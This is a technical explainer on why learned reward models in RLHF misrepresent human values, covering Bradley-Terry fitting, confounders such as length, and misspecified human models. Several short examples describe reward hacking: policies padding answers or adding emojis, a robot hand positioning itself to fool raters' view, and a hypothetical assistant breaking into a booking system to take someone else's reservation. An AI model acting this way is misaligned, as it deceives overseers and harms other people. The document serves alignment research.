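# Why learned reward models fail to capture human values: confounders and misread feedback

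## How a reward model is learned from human feedback

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that scores what an AI system does, such as the path a robot takes across a kitchen or the answer a chatbot gives. Developers then train the system to get high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers increasingly train language models on mathematics and code with rewards that a program can verify. No program can verify tone, tact or helpfulness, so developers still use a learned score for these qualities as a stand-in for what people want.

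That score may reward something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data, or the designers may have misinterpreted the feedback it is based on. Both errors begin when training converts a person's choice into a number.

### Why designers learn a reward

The reward in a game such as Go is easy to state because each game is either won or not. It is harder to state for most useful work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be computed from a robot's sensor readings. Designers can usually write a rough formula, but a system can score well on it without doing what they wanted. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, met the same difficulty with self-driving cars. Crossing a double line is illegal in California, but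 a car should sometimes do it. Her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives another example, in which a robot is told to clean a room and finds a carefully built house of cards there.

People can recognise good behaviour in such cases even when they cannot define it. But they cannot score everything a system does in training, which may amount to thousands of hours of experience. So designers collect a modest number of judgements and fit a reward model to them, which predicts the rest. Christiano and colleagues used 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Across their experiments, people judged under 1% of what the system did, and the reward model extrapolated all the other scores.

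### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Feedback comes in several forms, and three matter most here. In a comparison, a person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and the raters took three to five seconds to judge each pair. The researchers chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them numerical scores.

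In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for example by steering a robot arm along the right path or writing the ideal answer. A demonstration conveys more information than a single comparison, but some tasks are too hard to demonstrate. Few people can show a robot how to move if it has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

A correction changes a behaviour in progress, for example by pushing a robot's arm aside while the robot is carrying a cup. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that corrections take a lot of effort and depend on the skill of the person making them.

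### From a choice to a number

None of these is a score. To get one, designers need a human model: an assumption, written as a probability formula, about how a person's wants produce their feedback. For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the chance that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

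If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the chance of choosing A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A gap of three points would raise the chance to 95%, and equal rewards would make it 50%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference. We can therefore learn from comparisons how good an answer is relative to other answers to the same question, but not whether it is good in absolute terms.

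Fitting the reward model means running this formula backwards. The designer has a pile of recorded choices and looks for the reward function that makes them most probable. In symbols, the fitting procedure maximises the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is just a shorter way of writing the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example above, a rater who picks A contributes log 0.73, or −0.31. One who picks B contributes log 0.27, or −1.31, and that larger penalty pushes the fit to narrow the gap or reverse it. For language models, the reward model is typically itself a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

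In a simple case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as its accuracy, length and politeness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, that fitting this reward is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers. Nothing in the regression distinguishes a feature that influenced the rater's choice from one that happened to differ in the same direction.

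### Why every method needs a human model

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of a broader formula, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied to ten kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice c from a set of options C, and assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better options are more likely but never certain:

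P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the set. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley-Terry, so the example again gives 73%. At β = 3 the probability for the same pair rises to 95%, and it approaches 100% as β grows without limit.

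The set of options a person is assumed to choose from depends on the form of feedback. For a comparison, it is the two behaviours on the screen. For a demonstration, it is every path the person could have shown, which the designer has to guess. Corrections need a further assumption, because the reward is defined over whole paths and a push on the robot's arm happens at a single moment. One method smoothly bends the rest of the planned path to pass through the new point, then assumes the person preferred the result to what any other push would have produced. If the person only meant to keep a cup away from a laptop but also lowered the arm a little while pushing it, the method also treats the lowering as evidence of what they want.

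Jeon and colleagues give two cases where feedback can't be taken at face value. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but anyone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. And people who give rewards and punishments tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it, so a punishment may mean that the robot did worse than yesterday, not that it did badly. Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the Bradley-Terry model to allow for rater error. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the better clip is. This lowers the 73% to 71%.

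*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that no method can work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how they go wrong. A method must also assume something about how people turn wants into actions. A person who loses at chess may want to win but be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. Any behaviour fits any reward if one is free to choose that assumption. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already grants complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because reversing both the reward and the person's competence gives an explanation about as simple as the original.

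Despite this result, people do infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. In practice, designers also build in a model of how people choose, such as Bradley-Terry or something similar. But this human model is then an input to the method, and the feedback alone cannot show that it is right.

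### Training a policy on the score

With a reward model in hand, the second step is to train the policy, which is the system that acts or answers. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually the designers subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − τ · KL(policy, starting policy)

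The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and τ sets how large the penalty is for moving.

The penalty is there because training a policy to maximize a roughly correct score tends to lead it to answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model scores nearly all of a thousand possible answers sensibly but grossly overrates five, a random sample would seldom include one of the five, but a policy trained to find the highest score will tend to produce them. They are likely to be odd answers unlike those in the training comparisons, because the comparisons did not constrain the reward model's scores for such answers. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model is typically "inaccurate off-distribution, which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Language models trained without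 the penalty often drift into nonsense that scores well.

Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version in the video game Pong. When they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless identical volleys. The comparisons came from a program that read the game's true score, so no rater had made a mistake. The early play had given the reward model too little to learn from. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps, and so does the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the cases on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty does not correct the score, though, and Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable whenever the target is a learned model.

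Rafailov and colleagues merged the two steps in a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They showed that the best policy under the penalised objective implies a reward. For any answer, this reward is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

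### Two ways to go wrong

Dragan's talk gives a hypothetical example of each failure. In the first, raters like answers with a few emojis. Suppose the reward model learns to give half a point per emoji. An answer with two emojis then scores one point higher than an otherwise equal answer with none, so the model predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time, which may be accurate. But forty emojis add twenty points, more than any improvement in substance could add, so the policy fills every answer with them. The raters' choices were sound, but nobody showed them an answer with forty emojis, which they would have rejected.

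The emojis here are a confounder, which in this literature commonly means a feature that accompanies the intended quality in the training data but is not itself wanted. Many papers call this a "spurious feature" instead. Statisticians use "confounder" more strictly, for a common cause of two things, such as hot weather, which raises both ice-cream sales and drownings. A strict confounder in Dragan's example would be something like a warm writing style that produced both the emojis and the qualities raters liked. The looser sense also covers the case where raters did enjoy an emoji or two and the reward model gave ever higher scores for more emojis.

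In the second example, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation with the user's name. The user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs up. Under a human model in which approval is a judgement of everything the assistant did, the break-in counts as good behaviour. But the user was judging only what was on the screen, and would have objected to the break-in. This is misread feedback, because the human model is wrong about how the user arrived at the thumbs up.

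Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen that looked the same as reaching for it.

More data helps with confounders but reinforces errors from misread feedback. Comparisons that include bad answers full of emojis would teach the reward model that emojis don't make an answer good. More thumbs up from users who cannot see the booking system would only confirm the error, so the designers have to show users more or change the human model. Dragan similarly says that tracking uncertainty about the reward helps with spurious correlations but not with biased feedback.

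Confounders and misread feedback can be hard to tell apart from a chatbot's behavior. For example, a chatbot might sound confident when it is wrong for either reason. Perhaps confident answers in the training data were mostly correct, so raters rightly preferred them and the reward model learned to reward confidence. Or perhaps the raters could not check the facts and chose whichever answer sounded more confident. The reward model may be the same in both cases, but more comparisons from the same raters would improve it only in the first.

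## Theory: why a reward model puts weight on confounders

A reward model can put weight on a confounder even with unlimited, correctly labeled data. The simplest case has two features, one easier for the model to measure than the other.

### An example without labelling errors

Suppose people comparing answers always pick the one with higher quality, regardless of length, but better answers tend to be longer. Quality and length each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The reward model can measure length exactly, but it can only estimate quality, because it is hard to tell whether an argument holds or a citation is real. Its estimate is the true quality plus random noise with variance 1.

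Call the weight on measured quality a and the weight on length b. The best linear estimate of true quality solves two equations:

2a + 0.8b = 1

0.8a + b = 0.8

The 2 is the variance of measured quality, half of it signal and half noise. The 0.8 on the left is the covariance between measured quality and length, and the right-hand sides are the covariances of each with true quality. The solution is a = 0.26 and b = 0.59, so length gets more than twice the weight of measured quality.

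This estimate explains 74% of the variance in quality, while measured quality alone explains 50%. If all the variables are normally distributed, the estimate picks the better of two answers 83% of the time, compared with 75% without length. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices would weight the two features in the same proportion. Developers who select reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons would therefore choose the one that uses length.

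If the noise has variance v, the weight on length is 0.8v / (0.36 + v). This is zero when the model measures quality exactly, 0.17 when v = 0.1, and 0.59 when v = 1. Length gets weight because it carries information about quality that the model's noisy measurement misses.

The reward model's weight on length becomes a problem when a policy trains on the score. Adding one standard deviation of extra words raises the score by 0.59, while improving quality by one standard deviation raises it by only 0.26. Padding is also much easier than improving. As the policy pads its answers, the correlation between length and quality breaks down. If it falls to zero, the reward model picks the better answer only 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that ignores length. If it reverses to −0.8, accuracy drops to 36%, which is worse than chance.

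### Other ways a confounder gains weight

When two features always change together in the training data, no fitting procedure can tell which of them people cared about. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with five items, three intended features and one spurious one, using comparisons from only three of the ten possible pairs. In those pairs, the spurious feature and one of the intended features always change by the same amount. The true weight is 0 on the spurious feature and 0.1 on the intended one, but the choices depend only on the sum of these two weights, so 0.1 and 0 fit just as well, as do 5 and −4.9. Gradient descent that starts from zero always changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends with 0.05 on each. More comparisons of the same pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise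 but would not change how it is split between the two features.

In other cases the data could separate two features, but training picks up one of them much sooner. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied this in image classifiers. These learn from labelled pictures and not from comparisons, but they too learn by gradient descent. One of their test cases is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. When they followed a network through training, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. They also proved that, in an idealised network, the background dominates early training if

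strength of background × (2α − 1) > strength of bird

where α is the share of pictures with the usual background, and strength is roughly how easily the network picks a feature up. If 95% of the pictures have the usual background, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. At 75% it has to be twice as strong. The theorem covers only the early part of training, when the network on average misclassifies birds on unusual backgrounds.

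Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a feature that the reward model learns early can keep its lead over harder features. The gradient from each comparison scales with 1 − σ(z), where z is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the model can use an easy feature to predict the choice with 95% confidence. The comparison then contributes a tenth of its original gradient towards learning the harder feature.

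A feature may also be good in moderation, like the emojis in Dragan's example. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that answers can be too short or too long, and that the best length differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. Suppose the true reward of an answer of L hundred words is −(L − 4)², so that 400 words is ideal, and the training answers have 100, 200 or 300 words. Their rewards are −9, −4 and −1. The best straight line through these points rises by 4 for every hundred words and explains 98% of the variance. At 800 words the true reward is −16, but the line predicts 19. A neural network can fit curves, but none of the training answers is long enough to show that the reward falls after 400 words.

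### What training converges to

Moya and colleagues wanted a general result showing that fitting a reward to comparisons normally leaves some weight on spurious features, however much data there is. Their paper is mostly about DPO, but they show that fitting an ordinary reward model is a special case, where the algebra is easier to follow.

Take one intended feature c and one spurious feature s. For each recorded choice, let d_c and d_s be the amounts by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one. The reward model's score gap is

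z = w_c·d_c + w_s·d_s

and training looks for the weights w_c and w_s that make the average of −log σ(z) as small as possible. At the minimum, the pulls of all the comparisons balance:

average of (1 − σ(z))·d_c = 0

average of (1 − σ(z))·d_s = 0

The curve σ makes these equations hard to solve exactly. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that score gaps are small and replace 1 − σ(z) with the straight line ½ − z/4. The error is below 0.02 for gaps of up to 1, and below 0.12 for gaps of up to 2. The two conditions become

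V_c·w_c + K·w_s = 2·m_c

K·w_c + V_s·w_s = 2·m_s

Here m_c and m_s are the averages of d_c and d_s, V_c and V_s are the averages of their squares, and K is the average of their product. Solving for the spurious weight gives

w_s = 2·(V_c·m_s − K·m_c) / (V_c·V_s − K²)

With many features, the symbols stand for vectors and matrices, but the solution has the same structure. Under the theorem, if m_s or K is nonzero, then w_s is "generically" nonzero too, meaning that it is zero only when the two terms in the bracket happen to cancel exactly. The theorem also requires a positive denominator. This excludes features that always vary together, so the theorem does not cover the five-item case.

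Moya and colleagues call the contribution of m_s mean bias. If s is length, m_s is positive when chosen answers are longer on average. They call the contribution of K·m_c correlation leakage, and describe it as weight meant for intended features that leaks into spurious ones. This description is a little misleading because the term is subtracted. When longer answers tend to be better, K and m_c are both positive, so leakage lowers the weight on length. If chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average, even though longer answers tend to be better, the formula gives length a negative weight. This makes sense because people who choose better answers without ending up with longer ones must be avoiding length to some extent.

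More data from the same source does not remove w_s, because m, V and K are already averages over the whole source. A larger sample brings the fitted weights closer to the solution above, which includes w_s. Moya and colleagues split the loss after deployment into two parts. One comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. The other comes from the difference between training and deployment, and sample size does not affect it. Their bound assumes limits on the size of the features and weights, and a deployment distribution that is not too different from the training one.

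The weight does harm only if the confounder's link with quality changes. To a first approximation, the fit to people's choices changes by half of w_s times the change in m_s. As long as longer answers remain better to the same degree, weighting length does no harm and can improve predictions. Moya and colleagues consider cases where the link disappears, where it reverses, and where the links of several spurious features change in different ways. Policy training alone can cause such a change, as the padding example shows.

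### When the two terms cancel

The theorem sets coincidences aside. But one of those coincidences is the standard assumption about how people label.

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight t on the intended feature and none on the spurious one. Let x_c and x_s be the differences between answer A and answer B before anyone chooses. The chance that a person picks A is σ(t·x_c). The chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by x_s if the person picks A and by −x_s if the person picks B, so on average by

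x_s·(2σ(t·x_c) − 1)

For small differences this is about x_s·t·x_c/2. Averaging over all pairs gives m_s = t·K/2, and the same steps give m_c = t·V_c/2. The bracket in the formula for w_s then becomes

V_c·t·K/2 − K·t·V_c/2 = 0

The spurious weight is therefore zero, and the intended weight is t, its true value. The differences don't have to be small for this to hold. When choices follow Bradley-Terry on features that the reward model measures exactly, the true weights are the exact optimum of the fit. With enough data and training, the weight on length goes to zero unless the correlation is perfect.

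In the length example, noise in the measurement of quality breaks the cancellation. Suppose quality and length there are differences between two answers, and t = 1. If the model measures quality exactly, V_c = 1, V_s = 1, K = 0.8, m_c = 0.5 and m_s = 0.4. Mean bias then adds 2.22 to the weight on length and leakage subtracts 2.22, so the two cancel. Noise in the measurement of quality raises V_c to 2 and leaves the other values unchanged. Mean bias now adds 1.18 and leakage subtracts only 0.59, which leaves the weight of 0.59 found earlier.

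The theorem lets m, V and K take any values. As Moya and colleagues say, their theory therefore does not require Bradley-Terry labelling, but it also does not explain why m_s should differ from the value at which the terms cancel. Their experiments do need a source for that difference, and the appendices show that this source varies from one experiment to the next.

Three of the experiments use linear models. One has no labeller, and the researchers drew the differences between chosen and rejected answers from a normal distribution whose mean they chose. Nothing links m_s to K, so the terms need not cancel. In another, the simulated labeller's preferences depend on the spurious features as well as the intended ones. The fitted weight then accurately describes the labels, and the set-up departs from the paper's assumption that changing a spurious feature does not change people's preferences.

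The remaining linear experiment tested the cancelling case, in which features are correlated and the labeller cares only about the intended ones. The weight on the spurious features rose, overshot and then drifted down, but was still above the predicted level after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation, but unfinished training may be enough to explain it. Suppose quality and length are measured exactly and have a correlation of 0.8, and the labeller gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. Gradient descent first raises both weights, because quality and length mostly move together. The weight on length peaks at 0.34, when the weight on quality is 0.58, and then falls slowly towards zero. Errors in the sum of the two weights shrink nine times faster than errors in the difference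 between them. At a correlation of 0.99, they shrink 199 times faster.

Stopping early therefore leaves weight on a confounder that longer training would have removed. A cap on the size of the weights, which Moya and colleagues use in some of their experiments, has a similar effect when the weights reach it, because sharing weight among correlated features lets the model fit the choices with smaller weights.

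In the neural-network experiment, the network relies on a spurious feature mostly because of measurement noise. The labels depend on quality alone. The network's input mixes ten intended features, each equal to quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, with several spurious ones. One spurious feature, the shortcut, equals six times quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. In units of quality, the shortcut's noise is only 0.025, so even an optimal predictor would rely on it almost entirely.

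In the language model experiment, the model chooses between hotels. The labels always favour the hotel with the higher true utility, which depends on price, distance, star rating and the amenities that suit the guest. The researchers calculated seven irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size and number of employees, from that utility, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The model has to estimate the utility from the description, which it will do imperfectly, whereas any one of the seven attributes tracks it closely. Training made only one pass through 5,000 pairs, so the model had little time to unlearn a confounder. Noisy estimates and short training could each have produced the result, and the experiment does not separate them.

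Real reward models certainly measure quality with noise, so the theorem's conclusion probably holds for them. If this noise is why they rely on length, a reward model that measures quality more accurately should rely less on length, even when it learns from the same comparisons. To reduce this reliance, developers can also look for data in which length and quality vary separately, such as the pairs of equally good answers that Moya and colleagues add in a method called tie training.

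### Who asks and who labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that it often matters which person compared which answers, although the theory so far has not depended on this. Much preference data comes from people who type a question into a chatbot, receive two answers and choose one, so the person who judges the answers has also chosen the topic.

In the paper's example, some users are medical experts and others are not. Experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of technical terms, and tend to like them. Expertise is a confounder in the strict statistical sense because it affects both which answers users see and which ones they prefer.

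Suppose experts write 90% of the questions about a rare disease and prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, while laypeople write the other 10% and prefer it 20% of the time. The technical answer then wins 74% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model with no information about the user will score it about 1 point above the alternative for everyone, including a frightened patient. A model fitted only to laypeople's choices would score it about 1.4 points below. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same way would not change the 74%.

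Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem in the language of medical trials. The question and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. The developer wants to know what people would have chosen if they had received different texts. The recorded choices are enough to work this out under three conditions:

- The recorded choice is the one that this person would make when shown this question and these answers.
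- Which texts a person sees has nothing to do with that person's preferences. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness, and the medical example violates it.
- Every combination of question and answers has some chance of appearing, which is called positivity.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Assigning questions to people at random would satisfy the condition on who sees which questions. Random assignment would not make people agree, and a single reward model would still average over experts and laypeople, but the average would describe the whole population rather than only the people who happened to ask.

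Positivity cannot hold for raw text, because almost none of the possible answers will ever appear in a dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, which is that every combination of the features that matter to people, such as tone, completeness and conciseness, can occur. A reward model can then learn about a new answer from old answers with the same features. But some combinations are rare. Chatbots seldom answer professional questions informally, and complete answers are seldom short.

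To see how much this matters, they took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs of answers, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. They then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

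| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary test accuracy hardly changes, so a developer looking only at that column would not notice the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, close to that in the third row. The accuracy loss is about 5 points even with no training correlation and about 10 points at a correlation of 0.9, so the correlation explains roughly half of the larger loss. In this experiment, the reward model learned the wrong balance between the two features even though both were wanted and the labels contained no errors.

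Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem that unlimited data could in principle solve, as long as the correlation is not perfect. Moya and colleagues say that unlimited data from the same source would not solve it. The two positions are compatible because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that the relevant features can be recovered exactly from the text, which lets the two terms in the formula for w_s cancel. If the model's estimate of a feature stays noisy however much data it gets, the model keeps putting weight on whatever correlates with that feature.

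When people's aims determine what they ask, some combinations of aim and question may never appear in the data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one part with ordinary requests, where people judged helpfulness, and another with attempts to provoke harmful answers, where they judged harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added synthetic labels that also judge each part by the other's standard. They told their reward models which standard applied to each comparison. When each standard appeared in training only with its own type of question, the models did well on new examples of the same kind. Their accuracy was just under 55% on requests from one part judged by the other's standard, where guessing would give 50%. The training data never varied the standard and the type of question separately, so telling the models the standard helped little.

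Differences between labellers can also help. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) consider several labellers who all care about every intended feature but may each have quirks of their own. If no quirk is common to all of them, the features they all care about are exactly the intended ones. Ng and colleagues prove that a method can then recover these features from the data, as long as the rewards are linear and the features and labellers vary enough. For example, if one labeller likes long answers and another likes formal ones, a method could discard both length and formality. But if every labeller likes confident answers, the method can't distinguish confidence from an intended feature, and hiring more labellers from the same population would not change that.

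Another result from Ng and colleagues applies when the developer can name and measure the confounder. It recovers the features that are statistically independent of the confounder, and a reward model can be built on those alone. This works well when the confounder is unrelated to quality. In the length example, though, quality has a correlation of 0.8 with length, so it is not independent and would be removed too.

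### Why low error does not guarantee good behaviour

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on cases like those in its training data, but training a policy on the model favors answers that the model scores too highly. Reward misidentification occurs when a reward model predicts held-out feedback well but a policy trained on it behaves badly.

A reward model's low average error on test data does limit how much true reward a policy can lose by relying on it. Suppose the average error is δ, and every possible answer to a question makes up at least a share p of the test data. The errors on any two answers can then add up to at most δ/p, since otherwise those two alone would push the average above δ. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer goes wrong only if the model overrates that answer or underrates the best one, so it loses at most δ/p in true reward. With ten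 equally common answers and an average error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1. Language allows so many possible answers that p is far below one in a million, and even at one in a million the same average error would allow a loss of 10,000, a limit too high to be useful.

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy gives only limited protection against the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues' derivation of DPO implies that the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/τ), where τ is the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers has a flaw that the reward model overrates by 1 point, and the model scores everything else correctly and equally. Its average error across the starting policy's answers is only 0.001 points. With τ = 0.1, the flawed answers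 become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, and the trained policy gives one 96% of the time. Setting τ = 1 would keep them to 0.3%, but it would also hold back real improvements, because an answer that deserved an extra point would become only 2.7 times as likely.

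## Theory: what follows when the human model is wrong

A reward model that measures every feature exactly will recover the true weights from enough comparisons if people choose as the human model assumes. When they don't, recovery is no longer guaranteed, and more feedback can make the result worse.

### An option the person never had

Suppose a person can have A or B and picks A. The robot's designers wrongly assume that a third option, C, was also available. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses about what the options are worth to the person:

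| Hypothesis | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is worthless | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C is best | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Under a Boltzmann-rational human model with β = 1, someone choosing among all three would pick A with probability

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 58% if C is worthless

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(3)) = 11% if C is best

The robot calculates that the pick is about five times as likely if C is worthless, so it raises its probability for that hypothesis from 50% to 83%. After five such picks, it puts the odds at more than 3,000 to 1. But the person could not choose C. Someone choosing between only A and B picks A 73% of the time under either hypothesis, so the correct probability stays at 50% no matter how often the person chooses.

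More feedback strengthens the error because each choice repeats it. Even a pick of B would multiply the odds by five, since all the apparent evidence comes from the person not taking C. Assuming the person is more reliable makes the error worse. At β = 3, a single pick gives odds of about 370 to 1.

The error also changes what the robot does. At 50%, C is worth 1.5 points on average, so the robot should fetch C. At 83%, C seems to be worth only 0.5 points, so the robot fetches A instead. This loses the person two points each time if C is really worth 3, but saves them one point if C is worthless.

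*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Nothing she does will reveal that the robot assumed too large a set of options. The robot can detect the opposite mistake, assuming too small a set, when a person picks something outside it.

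### Which choice-set errors do harm

To compare errors, Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that learns from one demonstration how to cross a grid containing lava. They varied which routes the person could have shown and which routes the robot's human model included. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong set of routes instead of the right one, so a negative value means the mistake helped.

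| Routes in the robot's human model | Could the person show the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's routes, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's routes, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's routes, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's routes, plus others | No | 2.06 |

Each average covers only 24 cases, and the median regret was zero in every row, so the first three averages are indistinguishable from zero. The last row stands out because of a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. No case in the two rows above it lost more than 1.7.

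The disastrous errors happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. Suppose someone who hates lava can show only two routes, one crossing 10 squares of it and one crossing 12, and shows the one with 10. If the robot thinks the options were routes with 10, 4 and 0 squares, the person appears to have chosen as much lava as possible, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. Including the 12-square route in the robot's set would reduce the error, because the choice would also show that the person had avoided something worse.

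Freedman and colleagues also proved that choice-set errors can cancel out on average. Their result requires that the person give the same feedback whichever set they have, and that designers mistake one set for another as often as the reverse. Each loss from a mistake in one direction then has a matching gain from the opposite mistake. Real mistakes probably happen more often in one direction, because designers can list what is on a shelf far more easily than they can tell what a shopper noticed.

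Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large set, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But the set in the A, B and C example is too large, and that error does harm whenever C is really the best option. Freedman and colleagues found a similar case when they simulated a person who thought the word "goal" meant that every route had to end there. The person never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

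### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the human model

A robot could instead treat the set of options as unknown. If the robot in the example starts out thinking C was equally likely to have been available or unavailable, then after five picks of A it gives a 57% probability that C is worthless, rather than more than 99.9%. With further choices, the probability moves back towards 50%, which is the correct value.

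This works because the designers supplied a short list of human models that included the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result concerns an observer who has not ruled out any human models. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions. One possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour.

Such a planner also counts as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

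- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they did at every moment, typing errors included.
- The person wants the reverse of what they did at every moment and always picks the worst action.

Any program for a full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program. The argument holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. It can fail in other languages, such as one designed to express the sensible explanation in a single character.

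Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer because they have to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, so an explanation that one observer finds sensible contains information about the observer as well as the person whose behavior it explains.

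If an observer rules out no reward, then whatever a system does, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

Designers who assume a human model need to know which errors in that model are tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this question for rewards learned from demonstrations. The analysis assumes unlimited data and uses two standards for success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

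A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no mistakes under either standard. The Boltzmann-rational model is much more tolerant, and meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. This covers careless people but not systematically biased ones. For example, if someone who would be better off taking the stairs usually takes the lift, the learned reward will favour the lift.

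Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β. If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, designers who assume β = 1 infer a reward gap of 1, and designers who assume β = 2 infer a gap of 0.5. Both groups rank A above B. The scale can still matter in policy training, where halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

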